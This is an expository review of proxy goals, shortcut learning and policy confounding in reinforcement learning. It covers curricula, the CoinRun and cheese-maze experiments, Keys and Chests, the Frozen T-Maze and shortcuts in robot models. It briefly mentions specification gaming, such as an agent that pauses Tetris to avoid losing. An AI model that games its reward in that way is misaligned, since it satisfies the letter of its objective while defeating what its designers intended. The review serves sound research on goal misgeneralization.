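# Proxy goals and shortcuts learned on simplified training stages

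## Simplified training stages and why they permit the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It acts in an environment, such as a maze, a board game or a simulated aircraft. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action according to its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions. A reward function then assigns the step a number, the reward. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, defines the return as the sum of these rewards until the episode (one attempt at the task) ends. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return. It usually runs over many levels, each a particular layout of the environment, such as a maze with given walls, start and goal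 position.

Designers often train an agent on an easier version of the task they care about and introduce harder versions later. The easier period is a simplified stage, and a planned or automatically chosen sequence of stages or tasks is a curriculum. Narvekar and colleagues give the example of Quick Chess, a game for teaching children chess, which starts with only pawns on a five-by-five board. The second subgame adds the king and a new objective, keeping the king alive.

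An agent can do well on an easy version of a task for the wrong reason. If the goal of a maze is always in one corner, an agent that always heads for that corner earns as much reward as one that looks for the goal.

### Why designers train in stages

The usual reason for a curriculum is sparse reward, which means that informative rewards come only rarely. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses the standard form: an agent on a grid receives 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is easy to write down and hard to learn from. Florensa (2017), in *Reverse curriculum generation for reinforcement learning agents*, gives the example of a robot arm that must slide a ring down a peg. An untrained policy moves the arm about at random and practically never gets the ring to the bottom, so every attempt earns 0. The training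 method compares the result of each attempt with the average success rate from the same starting position, and strengthens the actions of attempts that did better than average. Where all attempts fail, none did better, and the policy does not change. (The same happens where all attempts succeed.)

One could instead reward the arm for bringing the ring closer to the foot of the peg, but that produced a policy that smashed the ring against the peg. A curriculum changes the training conditions without changing the reward function, which Florensa considers a main advantage of the method.

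*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small mathematical model to show how bad the problem can get. The agent picks one number per episode and earns appreciable reward only if the number falls near a target. Let d be the initial distance between the agent's average guess and the target, in units of the target's effective width. In the simplest version of the model, once d is well above 1, learning time grows roughly as exp(d²/2)/d². Starting at d = 6 instead of d = 4 therefore multiplies the time by several thousand. With a dense reward, which gives useful feedback at any distance, the time grows only with the logarithm of the distance, and curricula help only marginally.

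Vastola and colleagues then add a cost of effort. Doing almost nothing can now become a local optimum, which they call quitting, and simulated agents that start near it stay there. The curricula they find useful begin with wide exploration, which in effect enlarges the target, and narrow that exploration as the agent improves. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that sparse rewards need not slow learning exponentially if exploration follows a suitable schedule. So there are good reasons to make early training easy, and avoiding simplified stages would often mean not training the agent at all.

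### What designers simplify

The most obvious simplification is to remove obstacles. Liu and David (2026), in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, train a fire engine to cross a burning forest on an eight-by-eight grid, and make easier layouts by replacing burning tiles with road. In evaluation, agents trained only on the hardest layout never reached the goal, while agents that had first trained on at least two easier layouts always did. Stages helped even though the agent also received small penalties and bonuses along the way, so sparse reward is not the only reason to use them.

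Designers also fix the position of the goal, sometimes without treating this as a simplification. In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent moves in a fifteen-by-fifteen room whose start and goal cells stay the same while the curriculum adds obstacles one at a time, beginning with an empty room. Liu and David likewise keep the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite corner at every stage. A room with sixty obstacles is much harder than an empty one, but it gives the agent no more evidence about whether the goal object matters or only the cell it occupies.

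Another method starts the agent near the goal. Florensa's algorithm places the arm close to the finished position and moves the start outwards as the policy improves, favouring starts from which the policy succeeds between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant in which training begins late in the task but evaluation uses only the normal start.

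Finally, designers reduce the variation between episodes. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI's researchers gradually widened the range of simulated conditions in which they trained the policy. They hypothesised that a wide enough range would stop the policy from memorising a special solution for each environment. By the same reasoning, memorising can work early in training, while the range is still narrow.

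In practice, these simplifications are combined. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a ten-stage curriculum for a small aircraft, in which the first target is close, slow and not accelerating. The policy moves up a stage when it intercepts 75 per cent of its targets. Such a rule measures success within the stage, so a policy that succeeds there for the wrong reason also moves up.

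### The cheese in the corner

In a simple example, a mouse starts in a random cell of a five-by-five grid without walls, and a piece of cheese always lies in the top right corner. The mouse receives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. It might come to pursue the goal "go to the cheese" or the goal "go to the corner". Because the cheese is in the corner in every training level, any path that reaches one reaches the other on the same step, so both goals give every path the same return. More training on these levels does not help, because no episode can distinguish the two goals.

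If the cheese is in the bottom left corner and the mouse starts in the bottom right, a mouse that pursues the cheese walks left and earns 1, while one that pursues the top right corner walks up and earns 0. This is a distinguishing level, one in which pursuing the unintended goal can earn less than pursuing the intended one. The training levels were all non-distinguishing, because every best way of getting to the corner was also a best way of getting to the cheese. Regret, the gap between the best achievable return in a level and the return the agent gets, is 1 for the corner-seeking mouse here but was 0 in training. If the cheese were halfway up the right-hand side, the same mouse would run into it by accident, and an observer would learn little about its goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tried the experiment in full mazes,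 and the agent went to the corner.

"Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, which leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training levels but to different behaviour elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. Suppose someone moves the cheese and adds walls to the grid. A mouse that finds its way round the walls to the empty corner has misgeneralized its goal, while a mouse that pushes against the first wall until time runs out has failed in capability. Both earn 0, so we have to look at where each mouse went to tell the failures apart. Goal misgeneralization can also be more harmful, because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can reach bad states that a helpless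 one never would.

The term "shortcut" is broader than "proxy goal" and covers any decision rule that relies on a cue that predicts success in training but not in general. If the mouse always starts in the bottom left corner, "four steps up, then four steps right" is a shortcut that involves no goal, and it fails if a single wall blocks the route. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning, except that the shortcut lies in the reward function the agent appears to follow and not merely in its policy. Langosco and colleagues add that an agent can misgeneralize a goal only if its training is diverse enough to teach robust capabilities; in narrower training, agents tend to memorise sequences of moves. A very bare early stage may therefore teach only a routine, and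 the later walls that make the agent competent may turn that routine into a proxy goal.

Some shortcuts come from the agent's own routine rather than the designer's layout. In policy confounding, that routine creates a correlation between what the agent observes and what it should do. A mouse that only ever reaches a certain crossing by its usual route can learn to turn right there, which is wrong when it arrives from the other side.

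None of this requires the mouse to want anything. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) attributes a goal to a model when its behaviour amounts to performing the corresponding task well. This doesn't assume that the model represents the goal internally or desires it.

### A correct reward function is not enough

In the cheese example, the reward function contains no error. It rewards the agent only for getting the cheese, and would do so wherever the cheese was placed. Shah and colleagues stress this point to distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, where an agent exploits a flaw in the reward that its designers wrote.

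One experiment by Shah and colleagues also used a kind of simplified training, in this case shorter episodes. An agent on a grid gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters but bring no reward. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always around and shields are worth having. In 200-step episodes, the monsters were often all gone after a while, but this agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not. Unlike the cheese grid, the short episodes did contain evidence against the proxy, since apples brought reward and shields never did. But always preferring shields lost the agent too little reward in 25 steps for training to remove the preference. A proxy can therefore survive training even if it doesn't match the intended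 goal perfectly.

The same pattern is familiar from supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules work only on the training data. Shortcuts also work on new examples from the same source, but fail on systematically different data, where the intended rule still works. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, number of white pixels and location. The network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer predicted the class.

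Always placing the cheese in the top right corner creates the same problem, but for a goal instead of a class. As before, testing the mouse in new mazes does not expose the proxy if the cheese is in the top right of those mazes too. In their passage on reinforcement learning, Geirhos and colleagues discuss an agent that paused Tetris to avoid losing and robots that adapt to details of a simulator, but not fixed goals.

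When the reward doesn't distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, other factors determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn, either because they use features that the network picks up more readily or because they provide reward more often. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the network's design also matters, because a convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have used location in the star-and-moon task. Neither argument shows that an agent must learn the proxy.

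### Two different faults

The cheese grid rewards only correct behaviour, but it leaves the goal undetermined because a mouse that pursues the cheese does as well there as one that pursues the corner. A worse early stage can reward behaviour that is wrong later.

*Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses a modified version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. At each step, a hidden variable determines both the colour of the box and the reward for pushing it into the goal. The reward is 10 when the box is yellow and −10 when it is blue, which happens three quarters of the time. The agent sees the colour and should push the box into the goal only when it is yellow. If a designer simplifies the game by making the box always yellow, the hidden variable still determines the reward, but the agent can no longer infer it from the colour. A push into the goal now earns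 ¼ × 10 − ¾ × 10 = −5 on average, against −0.1 for any other step. The best policy in this stage is therefore never to push the box into the goal, and in the full game that policy never earns the reward of 10. Li and colleagues tested several automatic curriculum generators that fixed the colour in this way, and the resulting agents failed to learn to push the yellow box. Simplifying the game by starting the agent and the box close to the goal left the right decisions unchanged.

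Later training has to supply the information that was missing from the cheese grid, but after the yellow box it has to reverse something the agent learned correctly from what it was shown. In both cases, it matters whether training is path-dependent, meaning that its outcome depends on the order of training as well as its total content.

One view is that learning a proxy goal on a simplified stage hardly matters in the end, because harder stages contain levels where the proxy fails, and the lost reward corrects it. An opposing view is that early goals persist through later training and hinder the formation of new ones. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides evidence for this view from maze agents. A third view is that the choice of simplification matters most, and that a simplified stage helps the agent if the right decisions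 stay the same but can harm it if they change, however carefully the designer orders the stages.

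## What agents learn when the goal stays in one place

Langosco and colleagues ran their experiments in Procgen, a set of arcade-style games in which a program generates the layout of every level. Procgen is designed to test whether agents cope with new layouts, so an agent cannot do well by memorising a few routes. Each agent saw only the pixels on the screen and normally trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. The reward was correct throughout, but the training levels kept fixed some feature that could have separated the intended goal from a proxy.

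### Moving the coin and the cheese

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to the end wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at random reachable spots. The agent still avoided the monsters, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Similarly, an agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

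Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm, a network with memory, and ten separately trained agents, and got the same result.

CoinRun scores are easy to misread, because an agent that just runs right will often hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a policy of random rightward moves and jumps. They think the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. They were promoting a proprietary remedy, which gave them some reason to make the standard agent look bad. However, Shah and colleagues reached the same conclusion another way. When they made the coin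 invisible, their agent's average reward hardly changed. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than one that could not see it, so the coin may have had a small effect on its behaviour.

Fixed goals were already common in earlier navigation research. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, trained agents in three-dimensional mazes and varied whether the start, the goal and the map stayed the same between episodes. With a fixed goal and map, the agent learned the goal's location in training, so it did not have to search, and its routes were close to the shortest possible. When the goal moved between episodes on the same map, the agent returned to it faster after finding it once, but its routes were clearly longer than necessary. Agents trained on 1,000 different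 maps did even worse. On a simple square map with two ways to the goal, they took the shorter one 50.4 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Dhiman and colleagues never moved the goal for an agent that had trained with a fixed one, so they did not demonstrate a proxy goal. But their results show that a near-perfect score on a fixed goal is little evidence that an agent can find a goal.

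In the CoinRun and maze tests, the object moved only after training had ended, so the agent that ran past the coin could not learn from the lost reward. With only one training stage, these experiments show that proxies form, but not that a proxy would survive a later stage with the coin in new places. Brown and Young come closer to testing this by training agents on two goal objects in sequence.

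### Yellow gems and surplus keys

Agents can also learn proxies other than places. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random positions, then tested it in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). If the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, it had learned the wrong goal.

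In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) traced much of this apparent preference for colour over shape to the colour channel an agent happened to rely on. They trained over 1,000 agents in a smaller maze. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is bright in both the red and green channels, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either. When 100 agents had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. When the line was green instead, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. These agents differed only in their random seed, which determined the network's initial weights and the training levels. On plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red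 line accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also noticed a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. Some behaviour was also very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one combined high competence with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line. Langosco and colleagues report consistent results across several seeds, but a few seeds would not reveal behaviour that appears in about one agent in 500.

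In the third game, Keys and Chests, collecting keys is the proxy and a useful step towards the goal. The agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach keys it had already collected, which were shown in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

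Object positions varied in this game, but keys were consistently scarce. Similarly, monsters were almost always present in the short episodes in which an agent learned to overvalue shields. A designer who simplifies a task by keeping the supply of some resource constant may therefore create a proxy even when object positions vary.

### Two proxies in one agent

PPO trains two functions together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates each state's value, the return the agent can expect from there on. Training makes actions more likely when they turn out better than this estimate. After training, only the actor chooses the moves.

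Langosco and colleagues tested what the agent's critic had learned in CoinRun by comparing its value estimates for 950 images from different points in a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also mapped which pixels most affected the estimate, and found that the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

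Making the end wall permeable tested whether the actor had learned the same proxy as the critic. If it had, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, all 114 times it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right, leaving behind the position with the highest estimated value. In ordinary levels, "move right" and "go to the wall" produce the same behaviour, so those levels could not show which one the actor had learned.

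Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The actor probably learned this goal because steps to the right usually led to states with higher estimates from the critic, so training strengthened rightward moves all along the level. No training level continued beyond the wall, so the actor never learned to stop there. The actor and critic diverged even though they shared the layers that process the image. They might diverge further with separate networks, since *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that separate actor and critic representations specialise in different information.

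This makes it risky to infer an agent's goal from its critic. Correcting the critic may not be enough either. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could still pursue a proxy even if the critic had learned the true values.

They also propose a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. The test compares how well two explanations predict a path: that it comes from an agent heading for some cell of the grid, with all cells equally likely at the outset, or that it comes from a "device", a fixed rule that picks each move from what is directly ahead. They tried this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Direct paths to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while mostly random wandering had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so in CoinRun and the mazes the evidence for a goal is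 still where the agent goes.

### Why varied walls did not help

Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization requires varied training as well as a suitable proxy, which excludes some cases that look similar. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent trained in a small room where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Its policy was a decision tree, a readable series of tests such as whether a certain object occupies a certain square near the agent. Reading the tree was enough to see that the agent could solve this room but had not learned the general goal. Further training in rooms with random goal and lava positions produced a tree that solved those rooms as well. Because the first agent saw only one layout, it may have just learned a route, which would be a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization.

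Both preconditions are easy to meet, because almost every realistic task needs varied training and most complex environments contain proxies. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent would then learn the proxy because it is simple or rewarded more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but left them caring more about food and love.

Their experiments support these two explanations unevenly. In Keys and Chests, the researchers suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because keys offered more frequent feedback than chests. That cannot explain the corner maze, where the mouse reaches the corner and the cheese on the same step. The remaining explanation is simplicity, which the researchers mostly infer from what the agent learned and did not measure separately. Difficulty seeing the coin and the cheese in a small image is not the whole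 explanation either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the corner maze and Keys and Chests with observations made of yes-or-no grids instead of pixels, and they found the same kind of failure.

The agent did not learn to look for cheese even though it trained on 100,000 different mazes. As in the small grid without walls, a policy that always takes the best path to the corner earns the maximum return in every maze with the cheese there, so it also earns the maximum average return over any mixture of such mazes, however many there are.

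The kind of variety in the training levels mattered much more than the amount. In their replication, Shah and colleagues drew training levels from a pool of almost 100 million, about a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used, and the agent still ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels.

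### Is the goal object missing or overridden?

An agent that runs past a coin may not represent the coin internally, or it may represent the coin but choose its path based on something else. In the second case, later training would presumably have more to build on.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs of the first case in CoinRun. They let a standard agent hand control to an expert policy whenever the agent's choice of action was uncertain, and tested this on 1,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent mostly handed over control at the far right wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely when it came across the coin.

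They then trained a second policy to decide when the expert should take over. One version, which received the raw image, called the expert in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another version, which received only the standard agent's internal features, called the expert less often with the coin present (6.1 per cent) than without it (13.4 per cent), and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since the features might contain a faint trace of the coin that the second policy failed to use, but it fits the original experiment, in which the critic did not respond to the coin.

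In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined fifteen networks from Langosco and colleagues, each trained with the cheese confined to a square region of a different size in the top right of the maze. The networks trained with the cheese in a single cell or a two-by-two region never pursued cheese outside the top right five-by-five region. The network trained with a five-by-five region had no single goal. In mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner diverged, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time and otherwise often headed for the corner.

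Mini and colleagues predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, using three distances, such as the number of steps to the cheese from the point where the routes diverge. Straight-line distance helped to predict the agent's choice even after they allowed for the number of steps, although it has no bearing on the best route through a maze. They also found eleven channels in the network that tracked the position of the cheese. By changing one number in one of these channels, out of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network, they could often send the agent to a place they chose. This network clearly represented the cheese, perhaps because the cheese had moved a little during training and tracking it had brought some reward.

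The most recent evidence comes from robot models that move an arm based on camera images and a written instruction. These models learn by imitating demonstrations, without reward, so "shortcut" is a safer term for their failures than "proxy goal". *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a benchmark for such models, attributes reported success rates above 90 per cent largely to memorised mappings from the training set. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six models by swapping the requested object with another one. Five closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

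Zhang and colleagues then blocked connections inside π0.5 to find out why it sometimes reached an object that had been moved. The instruction can affect the arm's movements through the processed image, where it helps to locate the named object, or directly from the words. By a stricter count that excluded successes a shortcut could explain, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So the model was locating the object and partly acting on its position, but the direct route usually sent the arm to the old place. With the objects in their original places, the model reached them in 199 of 200 attempts even without the direct route, because both routes led to the same place.

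Before π0.5 trained on the benchmark's demonstrations, its attention already followed a named object to a new position. This narrow final training stage left the ability to locate objects intact but added a shortcut that usually overrode it. Two related models had lost the ability before this stage began and did not regain it.

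## Shortcuts created by the agent's own routine

In policy confounding, which Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek named in *Bad Habits* (2023), the agent's own routine makes a cue reliable. In the corner maze and CoinRun, by contrast, the cue was reliable because the designer always put the cheese or the coin in the same place.

### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a small grid maze with two exits at the far right, one green and one purple. In the starting cell, the agent sees a signal in one of these colours. Reaching the exit of that colour gives a reward of 1, and reaching the other gives −1. Each step also gives −0.1, so the agent should take a shortest path. The agent always sees its own location, but it sees the signal only at the start and has to remember it.

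While the agent is still wandering about, it can end up in any cell after either signal, so its location is a poor guide to which exit pays. It then settles on one path for each signal, along the top of the maze after green and along the bottom after purple. From then on, being on the top path means that the signal was green. The agent can forget the signal, follow whichever path it is on, and still earn the maximum return. (Other shortest paths exist, but the habit works only if the two chosen paths don't overlap.)

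Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in this maze and regularly tested them in a copy with ice in the middle. The ice makes an agent on the top path slide to the bottom one, and vice versa. An agent that saw green and then slid down is on its usual path for purple, so it heads for the purple exit and gets −1 instead of 1. It could have walked to the same cells in the original maze, so the ice only takes it off its routine.

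In the learning curves, averaged over ten runs, the return at first rose both with and without ice. Once the agents had committed to particular paths, the return with ice began to fall, but they still did well without it.

To check that the agents were ignoring the signal, Suau and colleagues switched it from green to purple in the agent's stored observations and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a clear effect in the top right cell. This effect was weaker by 30,000 steps and gone by 100,000, while the effect in the starting cell had grown. The agent had therefore used the signal near the exits at first, then lost this ability with more training in the same maze.

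### What the agent can afford to forget

A state representation, written Φ, keeps some variables of the full state s and drops the others. In the Frozen T-Maze, the full state is the history of locations, signals and actions. A representation suffices in general if, in every state and for every action, it predicts the reward and the next representation as well as the full state would. In symbols, for every state s and action a, with s′ as the next state:

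R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

Pr(Φ(s′) | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

Suau and colleagues call such a representation Markov. The smallest one in this maze is Φ(sₜ) = (x₀, lₜ), where x₀ is the initial signal and lₜ is the current location.

Suau and colleagues call a representation π-Markov if it satisfies the same two equations under a policy π. The equations need only hold in the states that the agent visits when it follows π, and for the actions that π might choose there. Under the settled policy, the location alone is enough after the first step: Φ^π(sₜ) = lₜ for t ≥ 1.

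The second representation can be smaller because it has to distinguish fewer cases. An agent about to enter the green exit will get a reward of 1 if the signal was green and −1 if it was purple. A representation that drops the signal treats these two states as one, so it can't predict the reward in both. But under the settled policy, the agent never approaches the green exit after a purple signal, so the representation has only one reward to predict. In the extreme case, an agent whose policy is never to move needs no variables.

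Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a representation can use fewer variables in this way, the policy has confounded it. Their definition of confounding uses the do-operator, a notation from causal inference that distinguishes seeing a variable take a value from setting it to that value. The reward is certain to be 1 if we see the trained agent arrive at the green exit, but it could be 1 or −1 if we put the agent there ourselves, because the signal could have been either colour.

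Relying on the surroundings instead of memory can be a sound strategy. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, trained simple agents to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. Without a marked path, agents with fewer than 256 adjustable weights per action could not reach it. With the shortest path marked on the floor, smaller agents reached it reliably, and agents with 16 weights per action earned more reward than agents with 64 did without the marking. The marking stays correct wherever the agent goes, whereas the paths in the Frozen T-Maze reveal the signal only as long as the agent keeps to its routine.

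### Keys, clocks and postures

In another maze, Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key at the beginning of a corridor and open a door at the end. It can't see whether it has the key. In training it always starts at the key's end, so being far along the corridor comes to mean that it has the key. When Suau and colleagues started trained agents near the door without the key, PPO agents did badly.

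The paper's third maze, Diversion, shows that policy confounding doesn't depend on memory. The agent sees both its column and its row, but its best path stays in the top row, so it learns to ignore the row. It goes wrong when a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row.

A routine can also make an irrelevant variable useful. Suau and colleagues describe an example called Watch the Time, though they don't train agents on it. The agent sees its location and a clock. If it always starts in the same cell and takes the same path, it can infer its location from the clock and choose its moves by time alone. After a single delay, its later moves would no longer match its location.

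They also imagine an office robot that fetches coffee by one corridor and collects copies from the printer room. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with copies. To an observer this would look like goal misgeneralization, since the robot competently completes the wrong errand.

Suau and colleagues cite *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) as evidence from a more complex environment. Lan and colleagues trained 160 agents to control simulated robots, then made each agent take over in the middle of another agent's successful run. With a humanoid robot, PPO agents failed in 3.9 per cent of ordinary tests but in 81.6 per cent of takeovers from other PPO agents. With a four-legged robot, which is much harder to topple, the takeover failure rate never exceeded about 10 per cent.

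Lan and colleagues saw that different agents held the robot's upper body in different fixed postures. Suau and colleagues regard this as a simple form of policy confounding, in which each agent has memorised what to do in its own postures. That is plausible, but the agents may instead never have learned to recover from an unfamiliar posture, which would be a capability failure without any misleading cue.

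### Giving the agent more varied experience

The remedies Suau and colleagues suggest all widen the range of paths in the training data. PPO is an on-policy method, so it learns only from what the current policy does. DQN, an off-policy method, also learns from older experience stored in a replay buffer. In all three mazes, DQN agents still did well in the altered version long after they had settled on a path. But when the buffer held only the latest 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, it filled up with near-identical runs and performance on the ice fell. Letting the agent take a random action 10 per cent of the time prevented this, even with the small buffer.

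For PPO, Suau and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of the agent's actions with random ones. This stopped the decline in the Frozen T-Maze and helped in Diversion, but was not enough in Key2Door. Random actions can also be dangerous outside a simulator, and too many of them change which policy is best.

Another approach is to vary where the agent starts. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) used a cross-shaped grid in which the agent must reach the centre. Each of the four training levels had its own starting arm and background colour. Along the best paths, the agent could choose the right move from the colour alone, and a PPO agent that had mastered all four levels failed when the background was a new colour. The designer partly caused this by pairing the colours with the starts. But the agent could reach every arm in every colour,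 and over all those states the correlation between colour and the right move disappears.

Their method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps and trains the agent only on what it does afterwards. Agents trained this way coped much better with the new colour. The method also improved results on unseen layouts of a larger maze with four rooms. Agents that explored more throughout training covered more of that maze but did less well, which Weltevrede and colleagues attribute to less accurate value estimates. Lan and colleagues had similar success restarting agents from states in the agents' own earlier runs. For one of their training algorithms, this cut failures in takeovers by more than two thirds in most settings.

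### What the advantage function changes

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that the outcome can also depend on a detail of the training algorithm. Methods such as PPO adjust the probability of each action in proportion to a score. The score can be the Q-value, the return that the agent can expect after taking this action in this state. More often it is the advantage, the Q-value minus the critic's estimate of what the state is worth. The usual reason for subtracting the estimate is to make the updates less noisy, but Suau shows that it also weakens the effect of routine. The advantage A can be written as

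A(s, a) = (1 − p) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

Here p is the probability that the agent is in this state and takes this action, given what the representation retains. Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other state-action pairs that share the same representation. As a step becomes routine, p approaches 1 and the advantage shrinks towards 0.

Suau works this out for a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key but might learn to attend only to its own location. At the door end of the corridor, moving right with the key always has a Q-value of 1, but its advantage is 0.305 under a random policy and 0.006 under a policy that chooses the best action 90 per cent of the time. Moving right without the key always has a Q-value of 0, while its advantage goes from −0.695 to −0.994. Training with Q-values therefore strongly reinforces "move right" on every routine visit with the key and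 does nothing to correct the agent when it moves right without it. Training with advantages barely reinforces the action on routine visits and strongly discourages it on the rare occasions when the agent lacks the key.

The same calculation may explain why random actions failed to help in Key2Door. Even under a random policy, the agent has the key on 83.2 per cent of its visits to the door end, and this rises to 99.9 per cent if it takes the best action 90 per cent of the time. With two possible moves, a perfect agent would still take the best action about 90 per cent of the time after 20 per cent of its actions were replaced at random. It would therefore almost never reach the door end without the key, which is the situation it needs to learn from.

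Suau tested the idea in all three mazes, using PPO and a simpler related method, REINFORCE, with ten random seeds each. Agents trained on Q-values did well in the original mazes and poorly in the altered ones, while agents trained on advantages did well in both. After 100,000 steps in the Frozen T-Maze, the Q-value agents ignored the signal everywhere except at the start. The advantage agents used it throughout, but they also kept taking varied paths, so part of the benefit may have come from broader experience.

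These results seem to conflict with the original experiments, since PPO normally uses advantages and still failed there. According to Suau, most implementations rescale the advantages in every training batch, which cancels the shrinking. When he rescaled them in Key2Door, the agents failed in the altered version. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze. He says advantages can reduce policy confounding but don't guarantee a sound representation, and he draws no conclusion about more complex environments.

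### Training without disturbances

None of these experiments trained agents in stages, so the consequences for a curriculum are an inference. In a stage without obstacles or disturbances, an agent that has settled on a path rarely leaves it, so it can stop using a variable such as the signal without performing worse. Its performance suffers only when a later stage pushes it off the path. Waiting for near-perfect performance before moving the agent up a stage could make this problem worse, since the agents in the Frozen T-Maze stopped using the signal only after they had learned to solve the maze.

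Adding an obstacle may not restore the missing information either. Suppose the later stage always has ice in the same place and the ice always moves the agent to the other path. The agent could then learn that being on the bottom path beyond the ice means the signal was green, and go on ignoring the signal. The disturbance would have to be unpredictable to make the signal necessary again.

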